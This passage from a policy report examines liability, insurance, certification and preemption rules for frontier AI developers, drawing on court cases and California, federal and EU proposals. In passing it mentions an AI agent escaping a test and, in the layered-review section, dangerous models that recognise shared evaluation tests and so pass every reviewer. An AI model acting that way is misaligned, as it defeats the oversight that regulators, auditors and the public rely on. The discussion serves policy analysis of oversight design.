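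Besides charging a premium, an insurer can inspect a developer, insist on safeguards or refuse cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these measures reduce harm overall, given that insured firms have less to lose and may become careless (moral hazard). Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also cut prices to win customers and encouraged box-ticking.

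Trout argues that insurance can help only if something is already making firms too careless and the insurer is able and willing to correct it. He finds several causes of carelessness in frontier AI, including developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe, the race for market share and overconfident founders. Whether an insurer can and will correct them depends on the type of risk, its customers, the insurer itself and the competition it faces.

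He concludes that a broad requirement to buy some insurance would be the wrong policy. Developers could meet it with cheap cover for routine accidents, bought from insurers that compete by scrutinising them less. He recommends a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks only, with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that it sets up to cover only itself.

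This is the most convincing version of the idea, and it explains why a single insurer might be safer than a competitive market. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but his proposal would send the largest risks to a new institution. The companies that own a mutual could agree to be lenient with one another. The mutual's promise to pay for a $1 trillion disaster would also be worth little, so most of its value would come from inspecting companies and refusing coverage.

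By that point compulsory insurance looks a lot like approval. Weil admits that his version is partly regulation before the event. A developer would need permission from a private insurer instead of an official. The insurer may be more careful because its own money would be at risk, but nobody would have elected it.

### The government as insurer of last resort

The government can cover catastrophes that private insurers can't. The United States already does something similar for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The Act caps their liability, currently at about $16 billion.

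Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a limit on liability does not limit the harm. Weil accepts that such a bargain may suit reactors, which engineers know how to make safe, but thinks it would be a mistake for AI because it would relieve developers of the risk they most need to worry about. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that the public would bear the losses while the companies kept the profits.

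Trout's 2024 proposal is meant to avoid this by charging developers for the risk in advance. The government would promise to cover disasters, and a developer would pay a fee for each large training run. Price-Anderson fees depended on a reactor's power output, so an operator couldn't lower them by being careful. Trout would base the fees on regular surveys of experts, including the developers' own. Experts would be paid more when their answer proved more common than the group had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. The fees would help fund safety research.

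Charging such a fee at launch could change the decision in the catastrophe example without involving a court. A developer that had to pay $10 billion to launch now or $1 billion to launch later would wait. The fee is in effect a tax on risk, and it works even if the government could never pay for the disaster. Trout concedes that no government could compensate anyone for human extinction.

The scheme's weak point is its reliance on the experts' risk estimate. If they thought the delay would cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.1%, waiting would reduce the fee by only $3 billion, and the developer would launch at once. Anyone who can set the fee correctly knows enough to decide whether to delay the model, so the scheme has the same main difficulty as approval. Its advantage is that a developer can still launch if the benefits are worth more than the fee.

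### The cost of asking first

Approval looks better than liability in the catastrophe example partly because the regulator there has the right numbers, which a real regulator could easily get wrong.

The regulator might overlook what other people lose while they wait. The $5 billion was only the developer's loss. If hospitals, software companies and other users lost another $6 billion, the delay would cost $11 billion to prevent $9 billion of expected harm, and the regulator should allow the launch.

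The regulator might also misjudge the danger. At a cost of $5 billion, a delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than half a percentage point, and nobody can measure such chances that precisely. If the true reduction is 0.3 points, the regulator spends $5 billion to avoid $3 billion of expected harm. If it is 0.9 points, waiting would avoid $9 billion, and declining to wait is the mistake. A regulator who thinks the two are equally likely should still wait, because the average reduction is 0.6 points. Uncertainty is therefore a weak argument against requiring approval unless there is reason to think the danger is probably small.

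A rule that treats every model alike does more damage than an uncertain estimate. Suppose a delay would cost each of five developers $5 billion. Waiting cuts the risk from one developer's model by 0.9 percentage points and the risk from each of the others by 0.1. Delaying all five costs $25 billion and avoids $13 billion of expected harm, while delaying only the dangerous one costs $5 billion and avoids $9 billion. Approval is worth having if the regulator can identify the dangerous model, and the regulator should clear the other four quickly.

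Weil's remaining objection is that regulators are good at spreading established safety practices but bad at making companies look for new ones. A regulator that asks for a safety case rather than compliance with a checklist leaves more room for new methods. But a developer that has won approval has little reason to keep looking for them. Liability gives it a reason to look for ways to prevent harm, at least for harms it would have to pay for.

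Approval is therefore easiest to justify when it is limited to dangers that developers and their insurers could not pay for, with liability covering the rest. The same model can pose both kinds of danger, so a developer might need approval because its model could disrupt a city's power supply, and still be sued for harm the model caused at one hospital.

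## How compliance with one standard counts under another

If a model needs regulatory approval and its developer can still be sued over it, the law has to settle what effect the approval has in court. A judge could disregard it, let the jury weigh it, or dismiss the claim because of it. The choice determines who pays for harm that the regulator failed to foresee. It also affects whether the developer keeps looking for dangers after the model is approved.

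### Five legal links

From weakest to strongest, the possible links are:

1. The court ignores compliance. Under strict liability, a company that stores explosives in a town pays for the damage however many safety rules it followed.
2. The court admits compliance as evidence of care. This is the usual American rule for negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance with regulations as generally necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, because a jury may find that the rules asked for too little.
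3. The court presumes that a company that complied was careful, unless the claimant shows otherwise. Texas applies a similar presumption to products that met a mandatory federal safety standard. A claimant can overcome it by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the agency.
4. Compliance is a safe harbour, so the claimant loses even if the standard was inadequate. From 1996 to 2024, Michigan gave drug makers this protection for federally approved drugs, unless they had misled or bribed officials.
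5. Federal law preempts the claim. A state can repeal its own safe harbour, as Michigan did, but it can't undo preemption.

Presumptions vary a lot in strength. A weak one changes little, because it disappears once the claimant produces some evidence of carelessness, which a claimant in a negligence case has to do anyway. A strong one, like the Texas rule, makes the claimant prove an additional point.

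### One release under all five

Suppose Rowan, the imaginary developer, gets a certificate from an auditor before launching a model. The auditor followed a recognised standard and tested the safeguards and the monitoring separately. Rowan's engineers suspect that the two tend to fail together, but the standard doesn't require a joint test and Rowan doesn't run one. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital's network, a patient dies and the family sues.

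A joint test would have cost Rowan $2 million and prevented $6 million of expected harm, so it was worth running. Whether Rowan had a financial reason to run it depends on how much of that harm it expected to pay for. The percentages in the table are invented, but their order follows from the rules.

| How the court treats the certificate | What happens to the family's claim | Share of the harm Rowan expects to pay for | Rowan's expected saving from the test | Does Rowan run it? |
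|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it, under strict liability | They don't have to prove carelessness | 80% | $4.8m | Yes |
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs it against the engineers' suspicions | 50% | $3.0m | Yes |
| Strong presumption | They must also prove that the standard was inadequate | 30% | $1.8m | No |
| Safe harbour | They lose unless an exception applies | 5% | $0.3m | No |
| Preemption | The judge dismisses it | 0% | $0 | No |

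The last two rows have another drawback. If a judge dismisses the case at the start, before the family can demand Rowan's internal messages, people outside the company may never learn what the engineers suspected.

If the standard had required a joint test, Rowan would have run it to get the certificate, even with a safe harbour. A strong link can therefore work well when the standard is good, but when the standard is incomplete, it removes the main reason to do more. The low legal minimum that Kolstad and colleagues recommend works only because a court can still ask for more.

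### When a developer breaks the rule

Breaking a safety rule usually counts for more in court than following one. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy that was travelling at night without the lights the law required. New York's highest court held that leaving off the lights without an excuse was negligence in itself, so the jury could not find it reasonable. Many states follow this rule, called negligence per se. In California a breach creates a presumption of negligence, and elsewhere it may be only evidence of negligence.

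The claimant still has to prove that the breach caused the harm, and the harm must be of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. In the English case of *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to carry animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claimant lost because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a required test for biological weapons would not automatically be negligent if its model helped a hacker.

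California's SB 53 makes this link less predictable for AI because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A court might treat a violation as negligence, but it would first have to accept that a company's own document can set the legal standard of care. If it did, developers with more demanding frameworks would be easier to sue.

Under the EU's new product liability directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the harm the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help an injured person win damages, as well as exposing the developer to a fine.

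### Approved devices and approved drugs

Two Supreme Court cases a year apart show how much the effect of approval can vary, even when the same agency grants it.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's artery. Riegel needed life support and emergency surgery. The doctor had inflated the balloon beyond its rated pressure, in a patient for whom the label advised against using it, but the Riegels argued that the design and label were also at fault. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, spending an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a jury verdict against an approved design would be such a requirement, so the Riegels could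 not sue over the design. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules.

The protection depends on how closely the agency reviewed the product. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court refused to shield a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared only because it was substantially equivalent to an older product. The FDA spent about 20 hours on such a review, mostly comparing the two products, and did not assess whether either was safe.

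Drug makers did worse in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by direct injection. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid that method of injection. The trial judge let the jury consider the approval as evidence of care, but the jury still found Wyeth liable and awarded $7.4 million. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. Congress had never expressly preempted claims over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

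The Court later ruled for makers of generic drugs in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), because they must copy the original label and cannot change it themselves. So a company's ability to fix the problem on its own can decide whether approval protects it.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers looks much more like Wyeth than Medtronic. It can add a filter within days, and it learns about new misuse before a regulator does. No American agency gives frontier models anything like the FDA's 1,200-hour review. Much of the evidence in a system card compares a model with its predecessor, as the 20-hour reviews did. The argument for a full shield from liability would be stronger if a regulator had examined a model closely and barred the developer from changing its safeguards without permission, although requiring permission would also slow repairs.

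Under *Riegel*, FDA approval can block patients' claims even when a device proves faulty. In 2007, Medtronic stopped selling the Sprint Fidelis, an FDA-approved wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, because it could fracture. More than 200,000 patients had received one. Courts dismissed most of the claims patients brought because of *Riegel*, although Medtronic paid $268 million in 2010 to settle the litigation.

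### Ball's private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest case for a safe harbour. A government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer that chose to join one, met its standards and underwent yearly audits would be immune from tort claims for harm that users caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew the protection.

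The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when an agent escapes from a test. It also would not cover claims under statutes, including consumer protection laws. OpenAI could not have used it in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

Ball argues that AI is a platform technology like the telephone network, and that nobody expects a telephone company to pay for frauds its customers commit. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real standards for AI, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Lawyers, he argues, would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if it was not the most to blame. He adds that victims receive about 85% of the money under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines, a much larger share than in lawsuits.

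The telephone comparison works better for published weights than for hosted models, because developers already screen requests to their own servers and ban suspicious users. The vaccine comparison omits an important feature of that programme, which pays victims from a tax on vaccines. Ball's plan includes no fund for people who lose the right to sue.

Competing certifiers might also attract customers by being lenient. Ball would discourage this by letting the commission revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would end the protection for all its clients. This would give developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. But if two certifiers covered the whole industry, revoking one licence could immediately expose several careful companies to lawsuits, so the commission might hesitate.

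Ball would accept weaker versions. One would replace the safe harbour with a presumption of reasonable care. Another would limit the safe harbour to incidents with, for example, less than $500 million of property damage. Oddly, the second version would remove liability for harms that a large developer could afford to pay for, where liability works best, while keeping it for catastrophes, where it works worst.

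### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 began as a broader version of this idea. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification under the original bill would have been a defence to any claim for injury or property damage except one based on intentional misconduct, which would have protected a certified company even if it had been reckless.

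The committee gave the example of a taxi company that buys certified driving software, notices serious faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the taxi company nor the developer. The committee also warned that companies would be better off not looking for problems, since knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional.

A group representing claimants' lawyers argued that courts could already consider good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights because a certifier's standards were poor. In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a weak presumption of due care, which a claimant could overcome by introducing admissible evidence against it. By January 2026 the presumption was also missing from the list of provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor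 Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a later lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating the expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to use them. The auditors can take payment from the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

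That puts the law at the second link, close to what the claimants' lawyers had said courts could already do. The wording also makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whether or not the company passed. A failed audit could therefore help a claimant, which is fair but may discourage companies that doubt they would pass from commissioning one.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Congress would displace

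Preemption can remove a state's regulations, an injured person's claim, or both. Proposals for a national AI law often fail to distinguish the two, although a company could be exempt from every state safety statute and still have to pay damages.

Anthropic separates regulatory compliance from liability most clearly. In its framework, it proposes that compliance with federal rules should not in itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability, though the developer could still show a jury that it had complied. Under the same proposal, federal law should leave state claims intact, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. This position would also disadvantage Anthropic, which would get no protection in return for the evaluations it wants the law to require.

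OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors" and says the law should preserve accountability for severe harms. But it wants Congress to replace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" with a single national regime, which it called for again in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint does not say whether compliance would be a safe harbour or only evidence of care. OpenAI could consistently reject a blanket safe harbour and support a narrow one. Khan also expects years of litigation over which laws concern "the same" risks.

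The exact wording could matter a great deal. In *Riegel*, the Court read a ban on state "requirements" as covering claims for damages. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it read a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety as leaving such claims in place. If courts gave OpenAI's preemption the broader reading, the preemption would shield developers from these claims based on a review that cannot block a release and that developers may skip if the government misses its deadline.

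U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the bill would stop states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate deployment. Injured people could also still bring common-law claims, including product liability claims, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

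Large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Unlike the auditors in the White House Accord, these would assess whether a developer's safety framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. Their reports could be valuable evidence for either side in a lawsuit.

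A clause that preserves common-law claims may not preserve all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal law said that meeting a car safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because the government had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A developer could similarly argue that a verdict requiring one safeguard conflicts with a federal decision to allow several. Anthropic's proposal tries to prevent this argument by ruling out implied preemption.

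| Proposal or law | Effect of compliance on a victim's claim | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's certifiers | Safe harbour for misuse by users | States could adopt the plan, but Ball prefers one national law |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Safe harbour except for intentional misconduct | None |
| SB 813, April 2025 | Weak presumption of care | None |
| SB 813, as signed | Evidence | None |
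| Anthropic's framework | Evidence at most | Narrow preemption, only if federal rules are strong |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Not specified, but no blanket safe harbour | Preemption of laws on the same frontier risks |
| Great American AI Act draft | Existing law continues, so usually evidence | Three-year ban on laws specifically about development |

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU uses compliance with codes and standards mainly to simplify its own supervision. Under the AI Act, a developer can rely on the code of practice to show the European Commission that it is meeting its legal duties, although the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of this. Once the EU has formal technical standards for frontier models, a developer that meets them will be presumed to comply with the duties they cover.

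A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must show that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission must also consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

The code therefore carries more weight than evidence but less than a presumption, and only in dealings with the Commission. It doesn't bind a national court deciding whether a model injured someone. This division seems sensible, because the Commission can later revise its view of a developer, while a victim who loses a case usually can't bring it again.

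### What happened when aircraft makers lost some liability

Small aircraft provide rare evidence on what happens when a regulated industry becomes harder to sue. The FAA certifies their designs, but owners and passengers could once sue the manufacturer however old the plane was. American companies shipped almost 18,000 small planes in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, a decline manufacturers blamed on these lawsuits.

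In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most claims against the manufacturer once a small plane is 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared how accident rates changed when planes passed that age before and after the Act. Older planes may have more accidents anyway, but turning 18 had no legal significance before the Act, so a change at that age that appeared only afterward was probably due to the loss of liability.

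Helland and Tabarrok estimated that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. For example, they flew less at night and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. There were notably fewer of the accidents that pilots could do most to prevent.

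This is good evidence that liability can make users careless, and it supports limiting some claims by an AI developer's own customers. For example, a company that lets an AI agent make payments without any checks could have prevented much of any resulting harm itself.

The study provides much less evidence about protecting developers from liability at launch. The planes were already 18 years old, so their manufacturers could not respond by designing them less carefully. The manufacturers also remained liable for every new plane. A safe harbour for a new AI model, by contrast, would apply while the developer was still deciding how much to test.

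The Act also kept the right to sue for people who were not on board, such as someone whose house a plane hits, and for anyone injured after a manufacturer misled the FAA about a relevant danger. Ball's safe harbour has an exception for deceit but would stop claims by bystanders, who are often the people harmed when somebody misuses a model. A hospital can keep backups but can't strengthen Rowan's safeguards.

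### When several layers catch more mistakes

Most current proposals combine tests by the developer, an outside audit, some government oversight and the possibility of a lawsuit. Proponents usually argue that each layer will catch problems the others miss.

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half of each reviewer's misses happen because the model recognises the tests that all three use. Those models, 10% of all dangerous ones, get past every reviewer, and the total share that all three miss rises to about 10.1%. A fourth reviewer using the same tests would hardly reduce it.

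A reviewer with different evidence would help much more. If one of the original three worked with someone who studied records of real use and missed 30% of dangerous models for unrelated reasons, the pair would miss only 6%. That is fewer than the three reviewers who share their tests would miss, even though the new reviewer is less accurate than any of them. Khan sees a similar weakness in OpenAI's blueprint, because its evaluations, published reports, thresholds and audits would all depend on the same industry-influenced measurements.

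Adding layers also produces more false alarms if each layer can block a release. Three reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% of safe models would together reject about 14% of them if their errors are independent. It is better to give one body the power to block a release and let the others supply evidence or review the decision later.

A second layer of review adds scrutiny when the first body has to write down its reasons, and the second can demand the full record and has a different interest in the outcome. The Supreme Court noted in *Wyeth* that lawsuits can uncover dangers unknown to the FDA and encourage companies to disclose them. A lawsuit against Rowan could likewise reveal that the auditor never heard about the engineers' suspicions.

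Paperwork becomes the goal when a certificate gives a company legal protection and the certifier loses nothing if the model later causes harm. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by withdrawing protection from any company that hid an unfavourable result, as the Texas and aircraft laws do. They could also make careless certifiers pay part of the damages.

Each body may also rely on another to have done the work. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a site less secure if the guards leave the work to one another, or if managers take more risks because they trust the extra protection. The adviser who approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports left the work to others in this way, and the FAA's dependence on Boeing's staff over the 737 MAX had a similar effect.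 Reviewers are most likely to rely on one another like this when they see an earlier approval before they have examined the evidence, and when nobody has said which of them is responsible for what.

Giving each reviewer its own question would help. Rowan's auditor could test whether the safeguards and monitoring fail together, and a government agency could use its intelligence to estimate how many capable groups might attack. Each would sign only for its own answer, and its approval would count in court only on that question. If Rowan's auditor had tested for hacking but not for biological weapons, the certificate would help Rowan in the hospital case but not in a lawsuit over an engineered virus.
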